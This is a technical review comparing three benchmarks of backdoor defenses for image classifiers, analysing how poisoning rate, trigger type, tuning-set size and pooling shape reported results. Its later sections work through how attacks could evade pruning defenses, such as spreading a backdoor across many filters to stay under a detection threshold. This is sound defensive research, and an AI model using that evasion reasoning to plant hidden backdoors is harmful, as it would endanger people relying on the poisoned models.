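Three large benchmarks give different results on how the poisoning rate affects defenses. In BackdoorBench, the attack success rate (ASR) after defense rises with the poisoning rate for some defenses but rises and then falls for others. Dunnett and colleagues find that the rate matters little for most methods. Abad and colleagues find that defenses generally get worse as the rate rises. Much of the difference seems to come from which defenses each benchmark includes and how it averages the results.

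### The three designs

For the first version of BackdoorBench, released in 2022, Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks against nine defenses at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and five networks. This gave 8,000 results, including the runs without a defense. The table compares the extended 2024 version with the other two benchmarks.

| | Wu and colleagues | Dunnett and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
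|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Defenses | 16: filters, training methods and purification | 16: purification only | 16: filters, training methods, purification and detectors |
| Poisoning rates | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
| Networks | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large | ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121, ViT-B/16 |
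| Tuning set | 5% of the training data | 2, 10 or 100 images per class | varies with the defense |
| Experiments | 11,492 | 122,236 | over 3,000 |
| Results by rate | a curve for each attack and defense | box plots that pool all other factors | averages over attacks and networks |

The number of experiments in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many attack scenarios it covers. Dunnett and colleagues ran by far the most experiments, but these cover 288 scenarios (eight attacks, three datasets, four networks and three poisoning rates). They tested each defense on each scenario with three sizes of tuning set, and repeated each test ten times with different tuning images.

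A complete grid for the extended BackdoorBench would have 15,360 combinations of attack and defense, so about a quarter are missing. Some of the missing ones are impossible. For example, a clean-label attack alters only images in the target class, so it can't reach a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, where each class holds 1% of the images. The 288 scenarios include SIG, also a clean-label attack, at all three rates on Tiny ImageNet, where each class holds only 0.5%. Either SIG also altered images outside the target class, or its true poisoning rate there was lower than stated.

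Dunnett and colleagues used the BackdoorBench software, with its default settings for the methods it already contained. Differences in code therefore probably do not explain most of their disagreement with Wu and colleagues. Abad and colleagues integrated the defenses' own published code, also with default settings. They acknowledge that using the defaults probably underestimates several defenses, but tuning each one to each dataset would have been hard to do fairly.

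### Rising curves, humped curves and flat boxes

Wu and colleagues analyze the effect of the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, one of the 16 dataset-network pairs in their benchmark. They group the defenses by the shape of their ASR curves.

| Defenses | ASR after defense as the rate rises from 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, DBD, D-BR, D-ST | rises in most cases |
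| CLP | rises in most cases |
| Plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse | rises, then falls sharply |
| ANP, i-BAU | fairly low at all five rates, except against a few attacks |
| EP, BNP | no common shape; depends on the attack |

All the defenses in the first row try to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. D-BR and D-ST do this by checking how sensitive the model is to transformations of each image. Wu and colleagues suggest that these defenses miss more poisoned samples when there are more of them. Pan and colleagues' counts of missed images mostly fit this explanation.

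The third row contains methods that fine-tune the model on clean images. Neural attention distillation (NAD) first fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes the model assign images to one class, then uses that patch to remove the suspected backdoor. Min and colleagues attribute the fall at high rates to separated features, while Wu and colleagues attribute it to a poorer fit to clean images.

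EP and BNP both prune neurons whose activity has an unusual distribution. Wu and colleagues think this distribution varies with the trigger and the poisoning rate, which would explain why neither method shows a consistent trend. They also analyze ABL separately, because at some rates it isolates clean images instead of poisoned ones.

As the poisoning rate rises from 5% to 10%, the ASR may fall sharply after fine-tuning but keep rising after filtering, which could easily reverse the ranking of the two defenses. Wu and colleagues conclude that poisoning more samples doesn't always help an attacker against a defended model, because it also makes poisoned and clean samples easier to tell apart.

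Dunnett and colleagues mostly saw no effect of this kind. They tested four pruning methods (BNP, CLP, ANP and NPD) and four fine-tuning methods (FT-SAM, NAD, PBE and SAU), which had performed best in their overall comparison. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% made less difference than changing the attack, dataset, network or number of clean images. They note that this differs from the original BackdoorBench results.

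The exception was FT-SAM, whose ASR changed substantially when the poisoning rate fell. Of the 16 methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly improved on their baseline, which was plain fine-tuning for these two and fine-pruning for the pruning methods. A defender who expects a low poisoning rate might therefore prefer SAU, although its results vary more against SSBA and WaNet.

Min and colleagues found that FT+SAM got much worse against BadNets on ResNet-18 as the poisoning rate fell, but not on ResNet-50 or DenseNet-161. Dunnett and colleagues see a similar decline for FT-SAM in results pooled over four networks, so the decline is probably not just an accident of one set of runs.

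### Average results on CIFAR-100

Abad and colleagues report that robustness declines as the poisoning rate rises. On MNIST, several defenses work at rates of 0.5% to 5% but do worse at 20%. On CIFAR-100, the decline already appears at lower rates.

Their CIFAR-100 figures are averages over the attacks and networks. Each cell below gives the ASR after defense, then the clean accuracy, both in percent. The 0% column shows how the defense affects a model without a backdoor, and gives only clean accuracy.

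| Defense | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 3.6 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.1 / 2.9 | 17.4 / 2.8 | 23.1 / 3.1 |
| BadExpert | 82.4 | 66.8 / 81.0 | 73.9 / 82.1 | 87.9 / 82.2 | 98.7 / 80.1 |
| CBD | 44.1 | 30.4 / 48.0 | 46.0 / 59.9 | 13.2 / 46.4 | 37.8 / 40.6 |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2 | 55.9 / 69.2 | 65.7 / 68.5 | 80.0 / 66.7 | 95.1 / 63.9 |
| i-BAU | 39.6 | 24.6 / 39.4 | 24.6 / 40.2 | 25.9 / 38.6 | 26.2 / 38.2 |
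| META-SIFT | 12.6 | 8.3 / 12.6 | 22.7 / 12.3 | 47.5 / 12.2 | 68.3 / 9.1 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 32.0 / 65.1 | 33.2 / 64.5 | 20.5 / 61.8 | 25.0 / 62.1 |
| PDB | 71.6 | 34.3 / 64.6 | 36.7 / 64.8 | 22.0 / 62.2 | 20.7 / 60.5 |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4 | 48.6 / 62.2 | 62.4 / 63.2 | 78.0 / 61.2 | 84.3 / 55.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 41.4 / 53.6 | 63.5 / 57.9 | 79.6 / 55.0 | 95.3 / 46.5 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 26.7 / 55.2 | 18.1 / 55.2 | 17.9 / 53.3 | 17.5 / 48.4 |

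BadExpert and SCALE-UP are designed to detect triggered inputs during use, without changing the model. Incompatibility clustering divides the training set into groups to find the poisoned one. PDB plants a second, harmless backdoor meant to override the attacker's. Trap and Replace is designed to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network, which it then replaces. CBD and AIBD change how the model trains.

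AIBD has the lowest ASR at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, and only CBD has a lower one at 5%, but AIBD's model is only about 3% accurate, so its low ASR means very little. META-SIFT's accuracy is also low, near 12%. Trap and Replace, NAD and PDB each combine a fairly low ASR with an accuracy above 48% at every rate.

The ranking hardly changes among the seven defenses in the table with more than 50% accuracy at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Trap and Replace has the lowest ASR at all four rates, and BadExpert has the highest. NAD ranks second and PDB third, except at 20%, where they switch places. Large reversals can occur under individual attacks, as in Min and colleagues' experiments, but almost none appear in an average over several attacks and networks.

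CBD's rank changes more erratically. It is ahead of NAD at 0.5%, behind it at 1%, ahead again at 5% and behind again at 20%. No theory in the literature predicts this pattern, and it could be noise. Abad and colleagues ran ten trials with BadNets on ResNet-18 at a 0.5% poisoning rate and found that ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses.

ABL also loses clean accuracy as the poisoning rate rises. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 79.9% without poison, 70.0% at a 0.5% rate, 53.1% at 5% and 17.9% at 20%. This contradicts the prediction that unlearning does more damage when poisoned samples are rare, so mistaken unlearning of clean images at low rates cannot be the main cause.

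### Meaningless ASRs on ImageNet-1K

The ImageNet-1K results show how misleading ASR can be if the defense has destroyed the model. The first five numeric columns below are average ASRs in percent.

| Defense | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy at nonzero rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| META-SIFT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | about 71% |
| BadExpert | 0.1 | 58.4 | 57.3 | 69.0 | 68.8 | about 77% |
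| Trap and Replace | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 12% to 15% |
| CBD | 0.1 | 20.2 | 27.8 | 58.9 | 1.3 | 30% to 33% |
| NAD | 50.0 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.1% |
| Reback | 62.5 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 0.1% |
| ABL | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 0.1% to 0.2% |

NAD has an ASR of 50% even when nobody has attacked the model. Its accuracy is 0.1%, which is what a model would get by predicting the same class for every image in a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes. The ASR of such a model would be 100% if that class were the attacker's target and 0% otherwise.

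An average over a few such models would give figures like these, since 42.9% is three out of seven, 57.1% is four out of seven and 62.5% is five out of eight. ABL destroys the model at both the 0.5% and 20% rates, so the table is not evidence that it protects ImageNet models at the lower rate and fails at the higher one.

Only META-SIFT combines low ASR with high accuracy here, but on CIFAR-100 its accuracy was about 12% and its ASR rose to 68.3%. The gap is so large that the two setups may differ in something besides the defense, such as the use of pretrained weights.

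### Filters and purification respond differently to the rate

Abad and colleagues' summary fits only some of the defenses in their CIFAR-100 results. The averages below split nine of those defenses into two groups. The first group, which filters training data or detects triggered inputs, contains BadExpert, incompatibility clustering, META-SIFT, SCALE-UP, and spectral signatures. The second group, which changes the model or how it trains, contains i-BAU, NAD, PDB, and Trap and Replace.

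| Group | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and input detectors | 44% | 58% | 75% | 88% |
| Methods that change the model or its training | 29% | 28% | 22% | 22% |

The averages leave out CBD because its results are erratic and AIBD because it ruins the model. With both included, the second group's ASR is 25%, 26%, 19% and 25%, which still shows no steady rise. The increase in ASR comes almost entirely from filters and detectors.

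This is good evidence that the mix of defenses explains much of the disagreement. Dunnett and colleagues include no filters, the group whose ASR rises most consistently. The nine defenses in the first version of BackdoorBench include several that look for poisoned samples, and Dunnett and colleagues count only four of the nine as mitigation methods.

The small decline in the second group may partly reflect a change in the set of attacks between 1% and 5%. The averages include Narcissus, a clean-label attack, only up to 1%.

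Suppose NAD had no effect on Narcissus, which succeeds on about 69% of triggered images without a defense, on average over the four networks. NAD's average over five attacks at a 1% rate is 33.2%, so its average over the other four would be

$$\frac{5 \times 33.2 - 69}{4} \approx 24\% .$$

Dropping Narcissus could account for about 9 of the 13 points by which NAD's ASR falls between the 1% and 5% poisoning rates, and about 8 of PDB's 15 points. Describing the second group as flat would be safer than concluding that these defenses improve with more poison.

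The mix of defenses cannot fully explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues find a hump for NAD, which Dunnett and colleagues also examine by poisoning rate. Both studies use the same software, so something else must contribute.

### Stronger attacks at higher rates

ASR after defense can also rise because the attack has become stronger. In Wu and colleagues' results, ASR without any defense rises with the poisoning rate in most cases, so a defense that did nothing would seem to get worse as the rate rose.

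Abad and colleagues give undefended ASRs for each network and attack, averaged over the poisoning rates. These are the CIFAR-100 figures, in percent. AdvDoor's trigger is one fixed pattern optimized to mislead the model on many images.

| Network | BadNets | AdvDoor | Narcissus | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 99.33 | 99.96 | 82.39 | 49.62 | 45.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.41 | 99.22 | 83.96 | 51.24 | 47.87 |
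| VGG-19 | 98.04 | 99.73 | 61.29 | 37.02 | 34.15 |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.93 | 95.76 | 47.19 | 99.46 | 45.50 |

BadNets must work well at every rate on these networks. Its lowest average is 97.41%, on ResNet-18, so it must reach at least about 90% there at each of the four rates. Blended and WaNet have much lower averages, so they probably account for most of the growth in attack strength.

These averages don't show how strong the attacks were at each rate, but the results for incompatibility clustering give a rough estimate. The average undefended ASR, weighting each attack by the number of rates at which it could run, is about 74%. After incompatibility clustering it is about 73%, so the defense hardly affected the backdoors overall. Its ASR at each poisoning rate (roughly 56% at 0.5%, 66% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%) should therefore be close to the undefended ASR.

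On this estimate, Trap and Replace lowers the ASR by about 29 points at a 0.5% poisoning rate and by about 78 points at 20%. PDB's reduction grows from about 22 to 74 points. The spectral signatures filter does get worse at the higher rate, lowering the ASR by about 15 points at 0.5% and not at all at 20%.

The estimate is crude because the averages don't always cover the same runs. Abad and colleagues leave out configurations in which a defense failed to run. For example, BadExpert's accuracy of 82.4% on unpoisoned data is above the undefended average of 79.9% for the four networks. It matches the undefended average for the three networks other than VGG-19, which suggests that BadExpert's VGG-19 runs are missing.

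Abad and colleagues also write that researchers typically test low poisoning rates, "biasing results toward defenses". Judged only by the ASR after defense, their figures support this for filters but not for i-BAU, NAD, PDB or Trap and Replace. Min and colleagues found that low rates are the harder test for plain fine-tuning. Abad and colleagues' complaint that many papers omit the undefended ASR is better founded.

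Attack strength may also help explain why Dunnett and colleagues see little change. Their lowest poisoning rate is 1%. In Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, BadNets, Blended and LC already succeeded on at least 98% of triggered images at that rate, so they could barely improve at 5% or 10%. Weaker attacks such as SSBA and WaNet could still improve, so this is at most a partial explanation.

### How pooling can hide the effect of the rate

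Each box in Dunnett and colleagues' plots of the poisoning rate combines up to 2,880 results for one defense, from eight attacks, three datasets, four networks, three sizes of tuning set and ten repeats. If a lower rate helps a defense against some attacks and harms it against others, the median may barely change.

Min and colleagues' figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show that this can happen. The table gives the median ASR over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC, and the largest change against any single attack, which is LC in every row.

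| Defense | Median at 5% | Median at 1% | Median at 0.5% | Largest change against one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 3.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 94 points |
| i-BAU | 24.5% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 72 points |
| FT+SAM | 11.2% | 19.2% | 36.2% | 65 points |
| NGF | 11.9% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 34 points |

NGF's median stays within about three points, although its ASR against LC more than doubles as the poisoning rate falls from 5% to 1%. ANP's median reaches only 10%, although it fails almost completely against LC at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. FT+SAM is the only defense whose median rises each time the rate falls, and it also stands out in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark.

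This evidence covers only four attacks on one network, so it shows that pooling could have produced Dunnett and colleagues' result, not that it did. Box plots also show the spread of the results, so a large change in the same direction for most attacks would have shifted the whole box. Their finding therefore still suggests that the poisoning rate has no strong effect on these methods that is consistent across all settings, but it does not rule out strong effects against particular attacks.

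The choice of networks may further narrow the differences in the results. In the original BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large normally on CIFAR-10 and reached only 64.69% and 84.44% accuracy, compared with 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18. Dunnett and colleagues use the two weaker networks with BackdoorBench's default configurations.

Wu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning works better on models that fit clean images poorly. If so, it might change these two networks a lot even at low poisoning rates, and it would then improve less between 5% and 10% than it does on PreAct-ResNet18. This is a guess, because a model with low test accuracy may still fit its training images well.

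### What changes below 1%

Dunnett and colleagues start at a 1% poisoning rate, so they would miss any change below it. Such changes can be large. In Min and colleagues' tests, ANP suddenly failed against LC at 0.5%. Someone who tested only rates of 1% and above would have concluded that ANP was insensitive to the rate against LC.

The range of rates cannot explain why the hump disappears, though, because Wu and colleagues illustrate the fall for fine-tuning methods by comparing 5% and 10%, and Dunnett and colleagues test both rates.

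The upward trend in Abad and colleagues' benchmark appears even without the 20% poisoning rate. The average ASR for filters and input detectors on CIFAR-100 rises from 44% to 75% as the poisoning rate increases from 0.5% to 5%. At most, including the 20% rate makes the trend look stronger.

Results at the lowest rates may also be less reliable. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which images to poison, including picking them at random and picking those a clean model was unsure about. The selection method made a clear difference at a 1% poisoning rate but little at 10%. They also note that attack performance often varies considerably when researchers repeat an attack with a new random selection.

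The ten repeats in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark vary the defender's clean images, so they don't measure how much results depend on which images the attacker poisons, unless that selection changes too. Repeating the attack as well as the defense would be useful for comparisons at low poisoning rates.

### The size of the tuning set

The benchmarks also give defenders different amounts of clean data. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues allow fine-tuning methods 2,500 images, while Dunnett and colleagues allow at most 1,000. On Tiny ImageNet, Dunnett and colleagues allow up to 20,000 images, which is 20% of the training data and four times as many as Wu and colleagues allow in BackdoorBench.

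Dunnett and colleagues found that smaller tuning sets harm fine-tuning defenses more than pruning defenses. For FT-SAM, PBE and NAD, clean accuracy and recovery accuracy both fell considerably. The size of the tuning set could therefore change results at a single poisoning rate so much that the effect of the rate is hard to see.

A small tuning set might also prevent fine-tuning from working well at a 10% rate. If fine-tuning left the backdoor in place at both 5% and 10%, the ASR would not fall between those rates and the hump would disappear. This would explain the different results for NAD, but Dunnett and colleagues plot tuning-set size and poisoning rate separately, so their plots cannot confirm it. A small tuning set also doesn't make every method fail, since Min and colleagues succeeded with FST on just 50 clean images.

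Wu and colleagues' public leaderboard, which lists results for each combination of attack and defense, could help narrow down the remaining explanations. One could take only the purification methods and datasets that both benchmarks share, at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and pool the results as Dunnett and colleagues do. If the pooled results barely changed with the poisoning rate, pooling would be enough to explain the missing hump. If NAD still improved sharply at 10%, the different networks and tuning sets would be the more likely causes.

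## Large image benchmarks that vary the attack

In Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, changing the attack affects most defenses more than changing the poisoning rate. BNP, which prunes neurons with unusual activity, does well against BPP, an attack that coarsens an image's colors. But it is less effective against Blended than the other seven methods the researchers compare in detail.

Each of these comparisons pools up to 1,080 results per defense and attack. The results appear as box plots, without a number for each attack, so the order of the defenses is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

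The performance of SAU and FT-SAM varies less from attack to attack. SAU is weaker against SSBA and WaNet, and FT-SAM is weaker against Blended and SSBA. This suggests using SAU when Blended is the expected attack and FT-SAM when WaNet is. SIG is not one of SAU's weaker cases here, although *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* found SAU largely ineffective against it.

When the score is recovery accuracy, both methods also lose their advantage in consistency and vary with the attack about as much as the other defenses. They often stop the model from choosing the attacker's class without restoring the right answer.

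### Blended, SSBA and BadNets

Blended and SSBA are the hardest attacks to remove in this benchmark. Wu and colleagues likewise report a low DER against Blended on all four of their datasets, whatever the defense.

A low DER does not always mean that the backdoor survived. A defense that removes the backdoor completely without losing any accuracy scores

$$\text{DER}_{\max} = \frac{1+\text{undefended ASR}}{2},$$

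which is only 0.73 for an attack that worked on 45% of triggered images. This is unlikely to explain Blended's low scores on CIFAR-10, where other studies find that it succeeds almost every time at a 5% poisoning rate.

Blended can be removed, since FT-SAM brought its ASR below 5% in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. Zhu and colleagues had at least two and a half times as many clean images as Dunnett and colleagues allowed on that dataset, which may be one reason FT-SAM is weak against Blended in the pooled results.

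The evidence on SSBA is more contradictory. In Min and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was one of the easier attacks to defend against, and ANP, i-BAU, FT+SAM and NGF all reduced its ASR to below 7% at every poisoning rate. Part of the difference from Dunnett and colleagues' results may come from tuning, since Min and colleagues adjusted FT+SAM and ANP while Dunnett and colleagues kept the default settings. Dunnett and colleagues also tested other networks and harder datasets.

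BadNets is the oldest attack and uses the simplest trigger. Wu and colleagues find that most defenses score well against it. In the pooled results of Dunnett and colleagues, however, its ASR varies widely under most defenses other than FT-SAM and SAU. Dunnett and colleagues call this surprising, but the two findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues' DER comparison appears to use only PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning rate. A defense can remove BadNets in that setting and still fail on another network, at a lower poisoning rate, or with fewer clean images.

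### Static and dynamic triggers

Dunnett and colleagues found that most defenses left a lower median ASR, and restored more correct answers, against the four dynamic attacks than against the four static ones. Dynamic triggers should be harder to remove because they give the defender no single pattern to search for, but the researchers point out that several recent defenses, including NPD, PBE and SAU, specifically target them.

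Another possible reason is that three of the dynamic attacks (BPP, input-aware and WaNet) require the attacker to control the training, while all four static attacks (BadNets, Blended, SIG and LF, which adds a smooth low-frequency pattern) only alter the data. SSBA is the only dynamic attack that works by data poisoning alone, and it is one of the two hardest to remove. The comparison therefore does not show whether backdoors are easier to remove because their triggers are dynamic or because the attacker controlled the training.

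Some of the dynamic attacks may also have been weak before any defense was applied. Wu and colleagues found that at a 1% poisoning rate, SSBA, WaNet and BPP generally worked less well on VGG19-BN than on networks with residual connections. VGG19-BN is one of the four networks in the pooled results.

The shape of the error surface could be a further influence. Wu and colleagues took models with different backdoors and measured how sharply the error on triggered images rises when the weights change. Their measure is $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Near a minimum, a weight change of length $d$ raises the error by at most about

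$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}d^2 .$$

With $\lambda_{\max}=100$, a weight change of length 0.1 could raise the loss by 0.5. The loss surface was flat for SIG and LF but could be very sharp for input-aware, SSBA and WaNet, which use dynamic triggers. If sharp backdoors are easier to disturb, fine-tuning should remove these triggers more easily.

The link between a sharp surface and easy removal is conjecture, and it does not fit all the results. SSBA has a sharp surface but is hard to remove. BadNets is also sharp, despite its static trigger, and gives mixed results. A defender who tunes on clean images also cannot aim the weight changes in the direction to which the backdoor is most sensitive.

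### Easy attacks, hard attacks and attacks that never worked

Abad and colleagues found that the trigger made little difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but a large difference on CIFAR-100. This contrast is partly due to which attacks worked on each dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest undefended ASR among four networks, each averaged over the poisoning rates.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
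|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% to 100% | 97.4% to 99.3% | 79.7% to 83.3% |
| Blended | 100% | 37.0% to 99.5% | 84.7% to 90.8% |
| WaNet | 54.4% to 99.9% | 34.2% to 47.9% | 47.9% to 68.1% |
| AdvDoor | 2.7% to 5.9% | 95.8% to 100% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.1% to 0.2% | 47.2% to 84.0% | 0.2% to 1.7% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly work on MNIST even without a defense, so the MNIST results cover only BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Against these, NAD and PDB leave an ASR of about 10% to 18% with clean accuracy of 92% to 99%. An average ASR of 10% could still mean that the defense failed completely in one run out of ten.

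Abad and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB reduce the ASR of patch and blended triggers to 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Wu and colleagues, however, found that Blended resisted every defense on the same dataset. These results may not be comparable because the attacks differ so much in strength. Before any defense, Abad and colleagues' Blended attack worked on only 37% to 51% of triggered images on the three convolutional networks.

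Narcissus gets past both defenses. AIBD and META-SIFT lower its ASR, but they also reduce clean accuracy to below 10%, which makes the model useless. Trap and Replace offers the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. Without a defense, the average accuracy under this attack is about 80%.

Narcissus isn't the only attack that defeats NAD and PDB. NAD still leaves an average ASR of 20% to 25% at poisoning rates of 5% and 20%, where the benchmark does not include Narcissus. If BadNets and Blended contribute almost nothing, AdvDoor and WaNet must average about 45%. The same calculation gives just over 40% for PDB. (This assumes that no runs are missing from the averages.)

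The trigger matters much less on ImageNet-1K, where most defenses fail regardless of the attack. META-SIFT is the exception, keeping the attack success rate at or below 0.7% against BadNets, Blended and WaNet. The other two attacks do not work well enough on this dataset to test a defense.

Abad and colleagues also warn that a defense that handles the worst case can still fail in a simpler one. The warning is sensible, but their example, incompatibility clustering, does not really support it. With that defense, BadNets still had an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, only slightly below the undefended ASR of about 98%, and the defense seems to have done little against the harder attacks either. BNP is a better example because it succeeds against BPP, a later and less conspicuous attack, but fails against plain Blended.

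### What each defense assumes about the trigger

Most defenses assume something about the trigger or the neurons that respond to it. The third column below is conjecture based on that assumption, and the last column gives the relevant results.

| Defense | Assumption | Trigger that should cause trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The trigger covers a small part of the image | A global trigger | Clearly worse than fine-pruning overall |
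| i-BAU | One small change activates the backdoor in every image | A dynamic trigger | Worse than plain fine-tuning overall |
| SAU | A small change, different for each image, activates the backdoor | A warp | Less steady against WaNet, but also against SSBA |
| BNP | Poisoned images visibly shift the activity of some neurons | A trigger with a weak effect on many neurons | Good against BPP, poor against Blended |
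| ANP | Backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to weight changes | A trigger that relies on ordinary neurons | Good on three datasets, weak on Tiny ImageNet |
| FT-SAM | Large weights carry the backdoor | A trigger that relies on small weights | Less steady against Blended and SSBA |

The assumption that triggers are small has been tested most directly. A defense that reconstructs the trigger must limit how much the trigger can change the image. An L1 limit caps the sum of the pixel changes, whereas an L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of their squares. In a gray image of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a patch that changes nine pixels by 1 has an L1 size of 9 and an L2 size of 3. A faint overlay that changes all 1,024 pixels by 0.1 has an L1 size of 102 and an L2 size of 3.2. An L1 limit can therefore allow the patch but exclude the overlay, while under an L2 limit the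 two are almost the same size.

Dunnett and colleagues found that L1 methods had no significant advantage against attacks with sparse triggers, such as BadNets and input-aware, although they should do better against patches if the assumption decided the outcome. L2 methods did not reliably remove the smoother triggers of Blended and SSBA.

However, this comparison is between whole defenses, which differ in more than the limit on the trigger. Neural Cleanse also prunes the last layer, while i-BAU and SAU retrain the model. Of the three L1 methods they list, they tested only Neural Cleanse, and only on CIFAR-10. The classification of adversarial weight masking (AWM) is also uncertain, because they count it as an L2 method although their formula for it uses an L1 limit. A better test would run one defense, such as SAU, with each limit in turn and change nothing else.

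Wu and colleagues trained models with one version of a trigger and tested them with another. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch in the top right corner could activate a backdoor planted with a patch in the top left, but a patch in either bottom corner could not. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100. Backdoors generally responded to a wider range of triggers as the poisoning rate rose. A defense that reconstructs the trigger might therefore need a less exact match at high rates, but the experiment did not include a defense.

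SAU's results show that the match between a defense and a trigger doesn't fully explain how well the defense works. SAU is less steady against WaNet, whose warps may not fit the small changes that SAU searches for, because a warp can change the pixels along a sharp edge considerably even if the picture looks the same. But SAU is also less steady against SSBA, which adds a barely visible pattern to each image, the kind of trigger SAU assumes.

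NPD and PBE also depend on assumptions that can fail. NPD adds a small filtering layer to the network and trains it against a substitute trigger. Building that trigger requires the attacker's target class, which NPD estimates as the class the model ranks second for each image. Dunnett and colleagues note that NPD's inventors did not measure how often this estimate is right. PBE creates misleading images without choosing a class and assumes the model will assign them to the attacker's target. In its inventors' tests, at most 61% of these images were assigned to that class.

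### Why pruning depends on the attack

BNP uses the batch normalization layers found in many networks. These layers rescale internal signals and record their mean and variance over the training data, so poisoned images affect the recorded values. BNP compares these values with the same statistics for clean tuning images and prunes the filters (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) with the largest difference.

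Suppose a share $p$ of the training images carries the trigger, which raises a filter's average activity by $g$ standard deviations. If activity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the recorded mean rises by $pg$, and the recorded variance grows from 1 to $v = 1+p(1-p)g^2$. BNP's measure of the difference, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is then

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v + p^2g^2 - 1 - \ln v\right).$$

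At a 10% poisoning rate, $D$ is about 0.66 for $g=5$ and 0.007 for $g=1$, so a trigger that acts a fifth as strongly on the filter produces roughly a hundredth of the $D$. Blended could escape BNP if its faint overlay weakly affects many filters. None of the three benchmarks measured the strength of this effect for Blended or BPP. The BPP attacker also controls the training, which could separately change the recorded statistics.

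The evidence for BNP's assumption is also limited. According to Dunnett and colleagues, BNP's inventors showed the two-group pattern for a single filter and did not report how the scores are distributed across the layers.

ANP's weakness on Tiny ImageNet has no tested explanation. Wu and colleagues report high DER scores for ANP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, and a large drop on Tiny ImageNet. Dunnett and colleagues also find that ANP leaves a higher ASR on harder datasets, and that its loss of clean accuracy varies a lot on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. They used the same settings on every dataset. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the pruning setting very strongly affected both ASR and accuracy, so settings that suit small datasets may not suit Tiny ImageNet. A network with 200 classes may also have more neurons that are sensitive but unrelated to the backdoor.

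### Attacks hidden in parameter space

Some newer attacks are designed to leave no obvious trace in the model's weights. Abad and colleagues distinguish stealth in the input (the picture looks normal), in the features (the network's internal representations of triggered and clean images overlap) and in the parameters (no weights or neurons stand out). They describe Adaptive-Blend as stealthy in the features but not in the input, and WaNet as stealthy in the input but not in the features. Grond, an attack from 2025, is stealthy in all three.

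Grond's four inventors helped write the survey, but none of the three benchmarks tests Grond, so they do not show how pruning performs against it. The pruning rules do suggest how an attack of this kind could succeed.

CLP and BNP both score every filter in a layer and remove those that score far above the rest. CLP's score measures how strongly a filter can amplify a change in its input. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, both methods prune filters that score above

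$$\tau = \bar K + 3s,$$

where $\bar K$ is the layer's average score and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose an attacker spreads the backdoor evenly over $k$ of the $n$ filters, which all get the same high score, while the others share a lower one. The high scores then lie

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

standard deviations above the average, no matter how high they are. This exceeds 3 only if $k$ is less than a tenth of $n$. In a layer of 64 filters, the rule would catch a backdoor in six filters and miss the same backdoor in seven. Real scores are less tidy, but variation among the clean filters would raise the threshold further.

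Ordinary backdoors may already be partly spread across many filters. The CLP paper found a strong correlation between each filter's score and its actual response to a trigger. But Dunnett and colleagues point out that most filters responded at least a little, and that the filters did not split into clean and backdoored groups. A stricter threshold would remove more of the backdoor, but also more of what the model needs for ordinary images.

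Spreading the backdoor across many neurons should also weaken ANP, since no single neuron would be especially sensitive. An attacker could evade fine-pruning by placing the backdoor in filters that clean images also activate strongly. Fine-tuning might cope better because it does not need to locate the backdoor, but these benchmarks provide no evidence for that.

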